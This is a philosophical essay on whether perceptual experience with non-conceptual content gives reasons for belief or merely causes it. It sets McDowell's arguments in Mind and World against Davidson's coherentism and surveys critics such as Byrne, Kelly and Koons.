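# Rational and Non-Rational Constraint on Belief: What Non-Conceptual Experience Can Do

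## The question and the terms it uses

Perception constrains what people believe. A woman who looks at a square bathroom tile in good light will usually come to believe that it is square, and would find it hard to believe that it was round. Philosophers agree that the tile constrains her belief through her experience of it, but they disagree about what kind of constraint this is. Some think the experience gives her a reason for the belief. Others think it only causes the belief, and that her reasons have to come from elsewhere, chiefly from her other beliefs.

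The dispute is sharpest over experience with non-conceptual content, roughly, experience that represents the world without using the perceiver's concepts. John McDowell argued in *Mind and World* (1994) that such experience could cause a belief, or excuse the person who holds it, but could never justify it. Many philosophers think a good part of human perception is non-conceptual. If they and McDowell are both right, much of what people perceive gives them no reason to believe anything.

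### Five things "constrain" can mean

In the widest sense, a constraint on belief is anything from outside a person's thinking that limits or shapes her beliefs. At least five different relations in the tile case fit that description.

The experience may prompt the belief. Light from the tile reaches the woman's eyes, her visual system processes it, and she comes to believe that the tile is square. The same process may prevent her from believing that the tile is round. This is causal constraint, and it can operate where there are no reasons. Parrots, thermometers and pieces of iron all respond reliably to their surroundings, as Koons (2004) notes in *Disenchanting the World*, and that alone does not give them concepts.

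The experience may also make the belief hard to resist. In Zöllner's illusion, short slanting strokes across parallel lines make the lines seem to tilt towards one another. A person who has measured them and knows they are parallel still feels drawn to see them as tilted. Wrathall (2005), in *Non-rational Grounds and Non-conceptual Content*, takes this case from the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, along with the moon that looks bigger near the horizon than overhead. Unlike prompting, which ends in a belief, a pull like this can last a lifetime without producing one. Philosophers on different sides of the dispute may describe the pull as a weak reason that the measurement outweighs, or as no reason at all.

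The woman's belief is about that tile and its shape, and the tile makes the belief true or false. Philosophers call this the belief's empirical content. Koons, building on the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, describes how perception could help to determine this content. A child learns to respond to blue things with the word "blue" much as a dog learns to respond to the word "bone", and the training ties the word to blue things in the world. Koons treats such training as necessary for having an empirical concept but far from sufficient, because the word must also have a place in a system of inferences. The training alone does not give the child a reason for any particular belief about blue things. A belief can also be about the tile and be wrong. If the woman had taken it for an oblong, she would have been mistaken about that same tile.

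McDowell thinks that a belief cannot be about the world unless the world gives reasons for it. In *Reason and Nature* (2000), he explains that his main worry is how thinking can be about reality at all, whether or not it amounts to knowledge. He holds that thinking has empirical content only if it is answerable to the impressions that the world makes on the senses. Byrne (1996), in *Spin Control*, a comment on McDowell's book, does not see why. He can understand a worry about how people could think of dogs if no dog had ever affected their senses. But once dogs do affect their senses, he finds it unclear why the lack of an account of justification should make thoughts about dogs mysterious.

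An experience can also excuse a believer. If someone secretly gave the woman a drug that made every tile look square to her, and she had no way to tell, she would believe that the next hexagonal tile she saw was square. Nobody would blame her for this false belief. McDowell calls this exculpation, which frees a believer from blame without showing that the belief is justified.

Most people expect more than this of perception. They expect the look of the tile to give the woman a reason, something that counts in favour of believing that it is square. Rational constraint of this kind bears on what she *ought* to believe, whatever she goes on to believe. If the tile looks square to her and she has no grounds for suspicion, but she still insists that it is round, she seems to have made a mistake in her thinking as well as about the tile. A better reason can outweigh the one the tile's look gives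 her. If she measures two sides and finds that one is longer, she should no longer believe that the tile is square.

A belief can have a cause and a subject matter, and the believer can be inclined to hold it and excused for holding it, without having a reason to hold it. But something that causes a belief can also be a reason for it. Byrne points out that beliefs often cause other beliefs, and that many of these causal relations are also rational. The question is whether the relation between experience and belief is *merely* causal.

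### Conceptual and non-conceptual content

The content of a mental state is the way the state represents the world as being. The woman's belief is true, and her visual experience accurate, only if the tile is square, so both have content. On Byrne's test, a state's content is conceptual if a person must possess the relevant concepts to be in that state. He stipulates that to possess the concept SQUARE (philosophers often write concepts in capitals) is to have a capacity, in particular the capacity to judge that things are square. Nobody can judge that a tile is square without that capacity, so the judgement has conceptual content. If a person could have the visual experience without possessing the concept SQUARE, the experience has non-conceptual content.

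The woman has the concept of a square, but the question is whether she needed it to see the tile as she did, or whether a toddler without that concept could have had the same experience.

Byrne claims only that passing the test is sufficient for non-conceptual content. Failing it would not prove that the content was conceptual. Even if nobody could see a tile as square without having the concept, that might be only because the experience and the concept both depended on some further thing, and the concept might contribute nothing to the experience. McDowell wants a tighter connection, in which the same capacities that people use in judging are already at work when they see. Byrne complains that phrases such as "operative" and "drawing into operation" leave this connection unclear. *Yes, We Can*, a blog post on the same dispute, contains a related proposal to count a state as non-conceptual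 if a person can be in it without *exercising* all the relevant concepts. On that proposal, the woman could have the concept SQUARE and still see the tile without exercising it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) covers half a dozen arguments that some experience is non-conceptual. The argument from fineness of grain has drawn the most discussion. A person can see the difference between two very similar red paint chips without having a separate concept for each shade. She judges both to be "red", based on experiences that are much more specific than that judgement. Another argument is that infants and animals seem to see brown trees among green grass much as adults do, but lack the concepts adults would use to describe the scene. McDowell replies to the paint chip example that a person looking at a chip can think of it as having "that shade".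 Critics dispute whether a concept so tied to the moment is a concept at all.

All of this concerns what a person needs in order to be in a given state, and it leaves open what the state's content is like. As Byrne insists, someone could hold that the woman's experience and her belief have the same content, namely that the tile is square, and that only the belief requires her to have the concept *square*. Philosophers call this the state view. On the content view, perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content. Christopher Peacocke, a leading defender of non-conceptual content, takes conceptual contents to consist of concepts, and he developed a separate notion, scenario content, for perception.

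José Luis Bermúdez doubts that the state view can stand by itself. If perceptions and beliefs have the same kind of content, he asks, why should beliefs require concepts when perceptions do not? The obvious explanation is that their contents differ after all. Defenders of the state view can point to the different roles the two states play in a person's mental life, but then they need to explain why only one of those roles depends on concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports Bermúdez's argument but also lists replies to it.

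The choice affects the debate over whether experience gives reasons for belief. If the experience and the belief share one content, the step from seeing to believing seems unproblematic, since the woman accepts what her experience represents. Anyone who denies that the experience gives her a reason then needs an objection other than a mismatch of contents. If the contents differ in kind, a defender of non-conceptual reasons has to explain how one kind can support the other.

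### The space of reasons and the Myth of the Given

Sellars (1956), in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, held that when we call a state knowledge, we place it in "the logical space of reasons" rather than describe it. This space is the network of relations in which one thing justifies or counts against another, and to place a state there is to treat the knower as someone who can justify what she says. The Myth of the Given is the alleged mistake of thinking that something can justify a belief without drawing on conceptual capacities. Koons illustrates it with a green tie: on the view Sellars attacked, a sensation of green justifies the belief that the tie is green merely by occurring. Sellars objected by combining two plausible thoughts. A newborn baby can have sensations without learning anything, but knowing that something is green means classifying it, which takes learning. Having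 the sensation therefore cannot be the same as knowing that something is green. Sellars also thought that a person who reports "This is green" expresses knowledge only if she knows that such reports are reliable signs of green things in normal conditions, so that even the plainest observation depends on a good deal of other knowledge.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The dispute over non-conceptual experience comes from three claims, each of which has something going for it:

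1. Experience gives people reasons for their beliefs.
2. Only what has conceptual content can give a reason.
3. Experience has non-conceptual content.

Common sense supports the claim that experience gives reasons, since "I saw it" is about as good an answer as there is to why someone believes that the tile is square. The arguments from paint chips and infants support the claim that experience has non-conceptual content. The claim that only conceptual content can give a reason draws on Sellars, but his attack on sensations does not obviously extend that far. The sensations in the green tie example are not *about* anything, whereas a non-conceptual experience of a square tile is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. McDowell counts the appeal to such experiences as another version of the Myth of the Given. Byrne thinks that the difference between these experiences and sensations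 matters, because two states with content can stand in the sort of logical relation that a bare sensation and a belief cannot.

The three claims conflict only if the third covers whatever in the experience is supposed to do the justifying, and this report uses that reading from here on. Byrne notes that Peacocke takes the content of experience to be only *partly* non-conceptual. If so, an experience could give reasons through its conceptual part, and a person could accept all three claims as worded.

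McDowell denies that experience has non-conceptual content, since he thinks seeing already involves concepts. Davidson denies that experience gives reasons. He thinks it causes beliefs, but that only another belief can be a reason for a belief. He attributes no content to sensations, conceptual or otherwise. Peacocke denies that only conceptual content can give a reason, and argues that a non-conceptual experience of a square can make it rational to judge that something is square. Wrathall agrees with Davidson that non-conceptual experience does not justify beliefs, but thinks it *motivates* them, in Merleau-Ponty's sense of a link that is neither a cause nor a reason.

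Robert Brandom, also at Pittsburgh, is harder to place because he accepts McDowell's demand that the world constrain thought rationally but denies that experience has to provide the constraint. In the account that Brandom (1998) favours in *Perception and Rational Constraint*, the facts cause a perceiver with the right training to make judgements. Sense impressions help to explain how this happens, but they have no conceptual content and the perceiver is not aware of them. The rational constraint comes from other people. A friend who knows that the woman is good at judging shapes can treat her remark that the tile is square as a reason to believe it, even if the woman could say nothing in defence of her own eyesight. The friend can also check her remark against the tile and correct her if she is wrong. Brandom thinks this is enough for the tile to have a rational bearing on her belief, and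 that McDowell mistakes the need for constraint by the facts for a need for constraint by *experience* of the facts.

### Two questions in one

The question of whether non-conceptual experience constrains belief rationally or only causally combines two questions. The first is whether non-conceptual content constrains belief at most non-rationally, meaning without giving the believer a reason. Peacocke thinks it can give a reason, and Byrne holds that McDowell has not shown that it can't. McDowell and Wrathall think it can't, so they face a second question, which is whether the remaining constraint is anything more than causation.

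Wrathall observes that McDowell and Davidson, despite their differences, agree that if perception is not conceptual, its relation to thought is at best causal. They both assume that whatever lies outside the space of reasons must belong to the world of causes and natural laws. McDowell has since withdrawn something close to that assumption. In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons* (2018), he concedes that *Mind and World* made it look as if there were only two ways of making sense of anything, by reasons or by laws of nature. He now treats explanation by natural law as one vivid example among the alternatives to explanation by reasons.

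The correction is general. McDowell was discussing kinds of explanation, with physics and biology as his examples, and he did not propose a third kind of link between experience and belief. But the correction does mean that someone who has shown that non-conceptual experience gives no reasons still needs a separate argument to show that it merely causes beliefs.

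## McDowell: only experience shaped by concepts can give reasons

McDowell argues against non-conceptual reasons in the first three of the six lectures in *Mind and World*, which he gave at Oxford in 1991. He starts with a worry about how thought can be about the world at all and reaches his conclusion about experience in several steps.

### The argument

1. People make judgements about the world. When a woman judges that a tile is square, the tile determines whether she has judged correctly.
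2. The tile can have this bearing on her judgement only through her experience of it.
3. Her experience must therefore give her a reason for the judgement. If it merely caused the judgement, it could excuse her for making it but could not justify it.
4. Only something with conceptual content can justify a judgement.
5. So her experience must already have conceptual content.

Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, notes that this is a transcendental argument, which moves from something nobody would deny to what must be true for it to be possible. It therefore commits McDowell to the strong conclusion that people could not think about the world unless their experience were conceptual. Finding that human experience happens to be conceptual would not be enough.

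For McDowell, to judge is to make up one's mind, and people are responsible for how they do that. Pietroski (1996), in a review of the book, illustrates the point with Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson. They observe the same scene, but at first only Holmes judges that a snake killed the victim. Holmes has reasons for his judgment, and Watson changes his mind once he sees them. Saying only that their surroundings affected the two men differently would leave this out. Judging therefore seems to involve some freedom from outside control, and it is hard to see how the world could constrain it without taking that freedom away. Reasons would do this, since a person who responds to a reason is still making up her own mind.

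The American philosopher W. V. Quine wrote that our beliefs about the world face "the tribunal of experience". McDowell, in *Mind and World*, likes the phrase but argues that Quine was not entitled to it, because Quine took experience to be the stimulation of nerve endings. Such stimulation may make a person likely to drop one belief rather than another, but it does not make it *right* to do so. Quine also held that people's picture of the world always goes further than their evidence, and he spoke of their "conceptual sovereignty" in forming it. McDowell replies that if experience only causes beliefs, it is not evidence for them, so there is no evidence for the picture to go beyond.

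Critics have mostly attacked the claim that only conceptual content can justify. McDowell argues that one thing justifies another by implying it or making it probable, and that such relations hold only among things people can grasp with concepts. A sensation with no content cannot imply anything. But as Wright states the requirement in *Human Nature?*, another review of the book, whatever justifies a judgement must have content, and a non-conceptual experience of a square tile has content. To exclude that experience, McDowell must also require that a person be able to state her reasons. Peacocke does not impose this second requirement, and Byrne argues that non-conceptual experience can meet it.

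### Excuses and reasons

Prejudice, wishful thinking and hypnosis can all produce beliefs for which the believer has no reason, as Wright points out. Suppose a hypnotist makes a man believe that there is a wasp in the room. The man cannot help believing it, so it would be unfair to blame him. But he could give no reason for his belief if asked, even though the hypnotist's suggestion fully explains it. If there happened to be a wasp in the room, his belief would be true, but he would still have no reason for it.

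McDowell thinks that if experience were a non-conceptual impact on the senses, every perceiver would be in this man's position. Ablondi's *Kelly and McDowell on Perceptual Content* quotes McDowell's remark in the book that appealing to such impacts "offers us at best exculpations where we wanted justifications". In his 1999 lecture, McDowell compares the impact to a dent in a wax tablet. Someone who studied the dent might work out what had caused it. Its shape would then be evidence for that person, who has concepts and is using them, but the dent by itself is not a reason for anything.

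The comparison with hypnosis is unfair in one respect. A hypnotist can make a man believe almost anything, whereas people with good eyesight seldom believe that they see a wasp unless there is one. Byrne coins the word "schmeason" for what a believer has when a belief is caused in this reliable way, and asks what would be so bad about having only schmeasons. McDowell would answer that people with only schmeasons would not have beliefs about wasps at all. His argument therefore needs, besides the distinction between excuses and reasons, the claim that merely causal contact with the world leaves thought without content, a claim Davidson denies. Wright finds it plausible and crucial to the book, but complains that McDowell does too little to develop it.

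### The seesaw

McDowell offers his view as a way to avoid choosing between two bad ones. Wright explains the choice by picturing an enclosure. Beliefs, concepts and reasons are inside it, and the rest of nature is outside, where things happen according to causal laws. Experience seems to belong outside, since it is an effect of the world on a living body.

Coherentists hold that only a belief's relations to other beliefs can justify it, and McDowell treats Davidson as their representative. On this view, the world causes people's beliefs but does not count for or against them. McDowell objects that thinking would then be "a frictionless spinning in a void". Anyone who shares this worry will want something outside our beliefs to justify them, and will be drawn to the Given. But the Given can only excuse a belief, not justify it, so people return to coherentism and face the same worry again.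 McDowell calls this a seesaw.

Wright doubts that "frictionless" is the right word for coherentism. A coherentist can reply that people do not choose what their senses cause them to believe, and that they must fit those beliefs together with everything else they think. On this view there is a good deal of friction, though the world only causes beliefs and does not give reasons for them.

McDowell avoids both coherentism and the Given by placing experience inside the conceptual sphere. Wright worries that this may only add experiences to the things that have to cohere. If the world still merely causes experiences, the gap now lies between the world and experience instead of between experience and belief. McDowell answers that when all goes well, what a person takes in is a fact. When the woman sees *that the tile is square*, she sees how things are. She does not first have an inner picture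 and then wonder whether the tile matches it. If she can think exactly what she sees, then facts are the kind of thing people can think. In this sense, McDowell holds that the world itself is inside the conceptual sphere.

### Concepts at work in perception

If experience involves concepts, perceiving may seem too much like judging, since people can decide what to judge but not how things look to them. McDowell responds by distinguishing two ways in which a capacity can operate. A person *exercises* her concepts when she judges, supposes or even daydreams. In experience, the world's effect on her senses *actualizes* the same concepts without her choosing, which is why McDowell writes in *Mind and World* that "one finds oneself saddled with content".

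McDowell borrows an account of judgement from the British philosopher P. T. Geach, who thought that concepts combine in a judgement somewhat as words combine in a sentence. To judge that there is a red cube in front of her, a person exercises the concepts RED and CUBE together, in the right combination. When she seems to see a red cube in front of her, her experience draws on the same concepts in the same combination, but passively. The experience therefore has the same content as the judgement would, and she can then accept that content or not.

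Reading works in a similar way. A person who can read English cannot look at a stop sign and see only shapes. She understands the word whether she wants to or not, but only because she has a skill that she also uses deliberately when she writes. At a 1999 colloquium on McDowell in Münster, Stefan Heßbrüggen-Walter offered another comparison, with a film hero whose martial arts training is so thorough that the presence of a villain sets it off.

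In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A person who has measured the lines judges that they are equal, but she cannot make them look equal. Pietroski finds some support for McDowell here, because the person has a reason to reject the appearance as misleading, and this seems to require that the appearance and her judgement have contents that bear on each other. The support is limited, though, because a non-conceptual experience of the lines as unequal would also conflict with her judgement.

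As Pietroski notes, McDowell allows that states with non-conceptual content may cause experiences, and that a scientific psychology may need to describe them. He denies only that such states justify beliefs.

### Second nature

McDowell thinks philosophers fail to see that his view is available because they assume that natural events are just those that scientists explain by laws. Experiences are natural events, which happen when light or sound reaches a living body. McDowell also accepts Sellars's contrast between placing a state in the space of reasons and describing it. If the assumption is right, no experience can belong among reasons.

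McDowell denies that nature includes only what the sciences describe. As people grow up, they acquire new ways of responding to things, above all by learning a language, and these become a *second nature*. A child who has learned to talk begins to respond to reasons as reasons. Her responses are events in the life of an animal, but to understand them we ask what counts for or against what, rather than which law they fall under. Seeing that a tile is square can be an event of this kind.

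Wright explains that without some such idea, a philosopher seems to have to deny that meanings and reasons exist, reduce them to something natural science can describe, or put them beyond nature. He thinks reduction is unlikely to succeed, for a reason that applies to perception. Suppose scientists identified the woman's experience and her belief with brain states and traced how the experience led to the belief. Their description would not show why the experience was a good reason for the belief.

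The idea of second nature removes an obstacle to McDowell's view but gives no further reason to accept it. It shows at most that an experience could be both natural and conceptual. It also makes the kind of experience he describes depend on upbringing, so infants and other animals must perceive their surroundings in some other way.

### Paint chips and "that shade"

In 1982 Gareth Evans doubted that anyone really understood the proposal that people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. He concluded that experience is more finely detailed than thought. McDowell replies that Evans was considering only general concepts, like those expressed by words such as "lime". "That shade" expresses a demonstrative concept, which is exactly as precise as the perceiver's experience because it gets its precision from the sample in front of her. She does not need to have the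 concept before she sees the sample.

McDowell adds that the ability to think of the shade must outlast the sample, if only briefly. Otherwise the supposed thought would be too close to what makes it true to count as a thought. Kelly suggests that the idea comes from Wittgenstein's example of a person who says "I know how tall I am" and puts his hand on top of his head to prove it. In McDowell's own example of a real thought about a shade, someone remembers the colour of a rose and would like her walls to be that shade.

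Kelly uses this condition to argue against McDowell. He imagines a subject who looks at two chips in similar shades of green, side by side, and always says correctly that they differ. A tester then shows her one of the chips ten times, each time asking whether it is the colour that was on her left before. She says yes five times and no five times. She cannot re-identify the shade, so by McDowell's own condition she lacks the concept *that shade*, although her experience distinguished it from its neighbour. Kelly thinks this is quite common. For example, people choosing paint prefer one of two chips, drop both, and can't tell which one they preferred.

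The test is imaginary, but a possible case is enough to refute a claim about what experience must be like. The facts about memory also seem to favour Kelly. Settegast (2023), in *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience*, defends McDowell but accepts that there is ample psychological evidence that people's memory for shades is limited.

McDowell could give up the re-identification condition, and Kelly is not persuaded by McDowell's reason for it. While looking at a colour, a person can think that it is darker than a McIntosh apple and lighter than a Burgundy wine, and Kelly sees no reason to deny that this is a thought. But Kelly has his own reason for requiring re-identification. If a man sees the same triangle ten times and says at random whether it is the shape he saw earlier, it is hard to believe that he knows what "that shape" is.

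One could also say that the subject sees *that difference* between two chips, rather than two shades that each need their own concept. Kelly admits that he isn't sure how to answer this, but he suspects that people can also tell two such differences apart without being able to re-identify either.

Ablondi defends McDowell against an earlier argument of Kelly's. Kelly took from Merleau-Ponty the idea that the blue of a woolly carpet would not be the same blue if the carpet were not woolly. He argued that a concept that could apply to any object misses this. Ablondi replies that a child who could not see a fire engine and a crayon as the same colour could not judge that they were. He adds that someone who sees a woolly scarlet scarf can form a concept of woolly scarlet. However, he agrees with Kelly that having a concept requires being able to apply it consistently, so the green chips are still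 a problem for him.

Other objections do not depend on memory. Settegast reports the objection that a person has to see a shade before she can think of it as "that shade", so seeing it cannot depend on the concept. There is also a puzzle about McDowell's rule that a thing has "that shade" if it is indistinguishable in colour from the sample. Chip A may look just like chip B, and B just like chip C, while A and C look different. B then has both A's shade and C's, which are supposed to be different shades.

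Settegast traces all these objections to the assumption that the sensory character of an experience is part of its content. On his reading of McDowell, sensory character is only the form in which conceptual content is present to the mind, so it adds no content for concepts to match. Kelly would disagree, since his subject can consistently tell the two greens apart, and he infers that her experiences of them differ in content. Connolly, in *Does Perception Outstrip Our Concepts in Fineness of Grain?*, agrees with McDowell that nobody can perceive a colour or shape without a concept of that type, but defends this without relying on concepts like *that shade*.

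Kelly's case is a stronger objection to McDowell's reply about "that shade" than to the argument that made him need it. McDowell might concede that the finest details of experience are non-conceptual and keep the rest of his view. But by his own argument, these details could not give anyone a reason. A woman who judged one green slightly warmer than the other because it looked warmer might then have no reason for her judgement. Kelly thinks McDowell cannot accept this, because McDowell holds that experience by its nature gives reasons.

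### Koons's dilemma

Koons agrees with McDowell that the Given is a myth but argues that McDowell has not solved the problem of how the world constrains thought. He asks whether an experience is conceptual because of its relations to the person's other beliefs and skills or because of something in the experience itself.

Koons finds the relational account more plausible. The belief that day and night regularly follow each other is evidence only in combination with the believer's other beliefs. Similarly, a sensation may bear on what a person should believe only because of everything else she has learned. But if she had learned other things, the same sensation would have had a different content. Koons borrows Paul Churchland's example of a society whose members perceive things as having high or low caloric pressure, rather than as hot or cold. (Caloric was the fluid that physicists once thought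 heat consisted of.) A sensation has conceptual content only as part of one set of concepts or the other, so it cannot show which set people ought to use, and neither can anything else outside their theory of the world. Koons concludes that McDowell's account is not appreciably better than Davidson's.

Koons sees three problems with the view that the content belongs to the experience itself. Concepts would no longer depend on one another as McDowell thinks they do. A sensation could have conceptual content by itself, which Sellars argued is impossible. And since McDowell says that the world is conceptual too, trees would have to contain conceptuality, much as hot things were once thought to contain caloric.

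Koons also argues that McDowell has to extend the conceptual beyond experience, all the way out to the tree we see. Light travels from the tree to the eye before anyone experiences the tree. If it is mysterious how non-conceptual sensations can rationally constrain judgement, it should be equally mysterious how non-conceptual light can rationally constrain conceptual sensations.

McDowell has an answer about the trees, because his claim about the world requires only that something a person can think, such as that a certain tree is tall, can also be how things are. It does not require trees to contain concepts.

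McDowell would agree with much of what Koons says about relations. Replying to a critic who had called him a foundationalist, he explained that other beliefs rest on experience in one respect, while experience depends on the person's wider view of the world in another. He could add that the world still constrains experience. A woman with the concepts HOT and COLD does not choose whether her bath feels hot. Her concepts limit which questions she can answer from experience, but they do not supply the answers. She can also have reasons to change her concepts, as physicists eventually found reasons to give up caloric. McDowell follows Sellars in thinking that inquiry is rational because people can correct any part of their view of the world, though never all of it at once.

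Koons expects McDowell to object that he is separating the world from the world as people conceive it, and then asking how the first could constrain the second. Koons replies that people would still face the question of whether to think in terms of hot and cold or of caloric pressure. That is true, but demanding that something outside every set of concepts answer it comes close to demanding the Given, which Koons himself rejects.

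His comparison with Davidson is harder to dismiss. McDowell himself writes that whatever people learn from experience already belongs to their system of beliefs and is "not an external constraint on it". Davidson could say the same about the beliefs that experience causes. The remaining difference is that McDowell's perceiver can treat the look of the tile as a reason while she is still deciding what to believe, whereas Davidson's perceiver has no reason until she believes something.

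## Davidson: experience causes beliefs and gives no reason for them

The American philosopher Donald Davidson accepted that a perceiver has no reasons until she has beliefs. In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge", first published in 1983, he wrote that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief". He thought the senses matter because through them the world causes people to have beliefs about it, and that people need nothing more from them.

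### The argument about sensations

Davidson argues that something can justify a belief only if it stands in a logical relation to that belief. Only attitudes with propositional content (content that a "that"-clause can state) stand in such relations. A sensation is not an attitude of this kind, so it can only cause a belief, and explaining what caused a belief does not show why it is justified. Davidson used the word "sensation", but Howard-Snyder points out in *On an ‘Unintelligible’ Idea* that Davidson meant to rule out every attempt to rest beliefs on the senses, whether through perception, experience or sense data.

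Davidson considers someone who has a sensation of seeing a green light flash. A philosopher might say that this sensation justifies her belief that a green light is flashing. Davidson replies that the justification comes from her *belief* that she is having the sensation. He thinks it absurd that the sensation could still justify her belief about the light if she didn't believe she was having it.

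Ayers, in *Sense Experience, Concepts and Content*, does not find it absurd. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain can report a flash in an area where they have no conscious sight, although they feel that they are only guessing. Ayers argues that these people lack sensory awareness of the light, and that believing they see it would not give them that awareness. Or the woman may never have learned what green looks like. Her experience then gives her grounds for a belief she does not hold, which is common.

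Ayers mainly objects that Davidson considers only opponents who think the senses present something inner, from which the perceiver infers that there is a light. But one can also think that the senses present the flashing light itself. The perceiver's belief would then not go beyond what the senses present, and she would need no inference to reach it. Davidson can exclude this view only by assuming that sensations have no content, which his opponents deny.

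Howard-Snyder also objects that philosophers who think experience justifies beliefs have never said that it does so *just* by causing them. They add a further condition, such as that the experience makes the belief likely to be true. Even a state with no content can do that. When his wife pinches him, he feels pain and believes that he does, and the pain makes it exceedingly likely that he is right. Davidson's defenders can answer that making a belief likely to be true is not the same as giving the believer a reason for it. A patient's high temperature makes it likely that she has an infection, but it gives her no reason to think so until she knows her temperature is high.

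The argument leaves experiences with non-conceptual content untouched, because these, as Byrne points out, can stand in logical relations to beliefs.

Davidson had a separate worry about experiences with content. Kertscher, in *Zwei Dilemmata* ("Two Dilemmas"), explains that if experiences were propositional, nothing would ensure that they were true, and most might be false. People would then have to check their experiences against the world, which Davidson thought impossible because "we can't get outside our skins" to find out what causes them. Non-conceptual experiences can be inaccurate too, so the worry covers them. But Howard-Snyder replies that a person can be justified in a belief without being able to *show* that she is. And the possibility of error does not stop beliefs from being reasons. To that last point, Davidson has to answer that he can prove most beliefs true but cannot prove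 the same of experiences.

### Why causes might be enough

Suppose a woman glances into her bathroom at dusk and finds herself believing that the tiles are grey. Then she remembers buying white tiles, and reflects that white things look grey in poor light, so she gives up the belief. The world caused her first belief, and her other beliefs gave her reasons to drop it.

This is roughly the coherentist picture that Wright sets against the charge of "frictionless" thought. Experience, in his phrase, is "the source but not the arbiter" of what people believe.

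Byrne mentions the familiar worry that a fairy story can be coherent too. Perceptual causes partly answer it, because a person who tried to adopt a fairy story as her view of the world would find that her senses kept giving her beliefs that did not fit. But the causes might be misleading. Wright notes that if they bear no rational relation to the beliefs they produce, then for all coherence shows, they could be anything at all.

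Davidson answers with an argument about interpretation. An interpreter meets a speaker whose language is wholly unknown to her. She does not know what his words mean or what he believes, and she cannot work out either without the other. She can observe only which sentences he accepts in which circumstances. If he accepts a sentence whenever rain starts and rejects it when the rain stops, she will take it to mean that it is raining. In doing so, she assumes that he is right about the weather. If she assumed instead that he was usually wrong about such things, she could learn nothing about the sentence's meaning from his accepting it in the rain.

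Davidson calls this assumption the principle of charity. He holds that a person believes whatever an ideal interpreter would take him to believe, so the principle isn't a matter of generosity on the interpreter's part. Such an interpreter has to work out what a speaker's simplest beliefs are about partly from what usually causes them. If rain usually makes the speaker accept a sentence, then he has rain in mind when he accepts it. Davidson concludes that many of a person's beliefs can be false, but most must be true.

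Each belief therefore starts with a presumption in favour of its truth. If it also coheres with most of the believer's other beliefs, she is justified in holding it. Despite the title of Davidson's essay, Brons (2016), in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification*, thinks this is better understood as a coherence theory of justification than of truth. The coherence of the speaker's belief about rain with his other beliefs is a reason to think it true, but does not make it true.

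The argument depends on much that philosophers dispute, above all the claim that there is nothing more to having a belief than what an interpreter could find. Even if the argument succeeds, Byrne doubts that it does enough to justify individual beliefs. The fact that most of a woman's beliefs are true does little to show that she is right about this tile. Davidson concedes that some beliefs may not be justified enough to count as knowledge, but he claims that there is "a pretty strong sense" in which people know that most of their beliefs are true. Byrne thinks the sense is pretty weak, since it takes philosophical reflection to discover the argument.

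### Whether merely caused states are about anything

McDowell objects that Davidson's argument "starts too late", though he doesn't dispute its steps. Davidson begins with a body of beliefs and argues that most of them are true. But a state can be true only if it is about something, and McDowell doubts that a state would be about anything if the world had merely caused it.

Wright tries to supply the missing reasoning. A judgement has its content because of its rational relations, meaning what it implies, what it conflicts with and what would support it. A cause is not related to its effect in this way. An experience, an evil demon or a mad scientist could each cause the same belief, so which of them caused it does not determine what the belief is about. Beliefs can therefore be about the empirical world only if some of their rational relations are to experience.

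This proves less than McDowell needs. It shows that causes alone do not determine content, and Davidson never thought they did. On his view, beliefs imply and conflict with one another and are also tied to the world by their usual causes. McDowell has to show that these rational and causal relations together are not enough to determine content.

Wright complains that McDowell dogmatically brushes aside the philosophers who try to explain content in natural terms, many of them by way of causes. The simplest such theory is that a thought is about dogs if dogs cause it. The standard objection is that this theory leaves no room for error. If a fox at dusk also makes a man think "dog", his thought seems to be about dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk, so he was not mistaken. More sophisticated theories try to pick out the right causes, for instance those that operate in good conditions. Wright is not sure that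 they succeed, and he adds in a note that they may deserve to be brushed aside. He also thinks McDowell's claim is too simple, because people have beliefs about things such as electrons, which never affect experience directly. McDowell accepts that what a thought is about can depend partly on the thinker's surroundings.

Byrne raises the same issue by imagining people who have "schmeasons", reliable causal links, in place of perceptual reasons. Whether a person with only schmeasons would lose her justification is disputed, since many philosophers think that a reliable cause is all the justification a perceptual belief needs. If someone asked why she thought the tile was square, she could still say that she had just looked at it and that her eyes are good. These are beliefs of hers, so Davidson counts them as reasons. But she would have nothing that counted in favour of the belief before she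 held any belief about the matter.

McDowell thinks that this loss would also deprive her beliefs of their content, and Byrne cannot see why. Byrne's puzzlement alone only shifts the burden of proof to McDowell. But McDowell already bears that burden, because he is making a claim about what is *necessary* for thought.

### The brain in a vat

McDowell's best attempt to carry it is a passage about a brain in a vat. Suppose a scientist keeps a living brain in a tank of fluid and connects it to a computer that stimulates it just as a body would. On the reading of Davidson that McDowell discusses, most of the brain's beliefs would be true, even though it seems that the brain would have the same experiences as an ordinary person and be wrong about nearly everything. An interpreter would take its beliefs to be about whatever usually causes them, namely electronic events in the computer.

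This does not reassure McDowell, who says it gives us "a dizzying sense" that we have less of a grip on what we believe than we thought. His objection is that the interpreter can swap one environment for another while everything seems the same to the believer. The things that the beliefs are about become "merely noumenal as far as the subject is concerned". "Noumenal" is Kant's word for things as they are in themselves, out of reach of experience. McDowell explains in a footnote that he does not mean that people would be wrong about their own beliefs. If the brain's belief is about electronic events, so is its belief about what it believes.

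Byrne explains the point with the example of a woman who sees a dog in a manger and takes her experience to reveal how things are there. The brain in the vat has an experience that feels exactly the same but is of an electronic event. If her experience could equally well have been of an electronic event, it does not seem to reveal a dog to her, and the dog is only its cause.

Byrne thinks that this is a serious problem for Davidson, and that Davidson could get out of it in either of two ways.

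One reply is to deny that the brain's experience feels the same as the woman's. Davidson already holds that the content of a person's states depends on her surroundings. Byrne suggests adding intentionalism, the view that the felt character of an experience depends only on what it represents. The woman's states represent dogs and mangers and the brain's represent electronic events, so Davidson could then say that their experiences feel quite different. As Byrne admits, intentionalism does not entail this, because it allows states with different contents to feel the same. Davidson also gives experiences no content, so Byrne suggests that he let felt character depend on the contents of beliefs, or of a person's intentional states generally. But the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who believes that they are equal. If how things look depends on content, it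 must be the content of some state other than her settled beliefs, and Davidson would have to say which.

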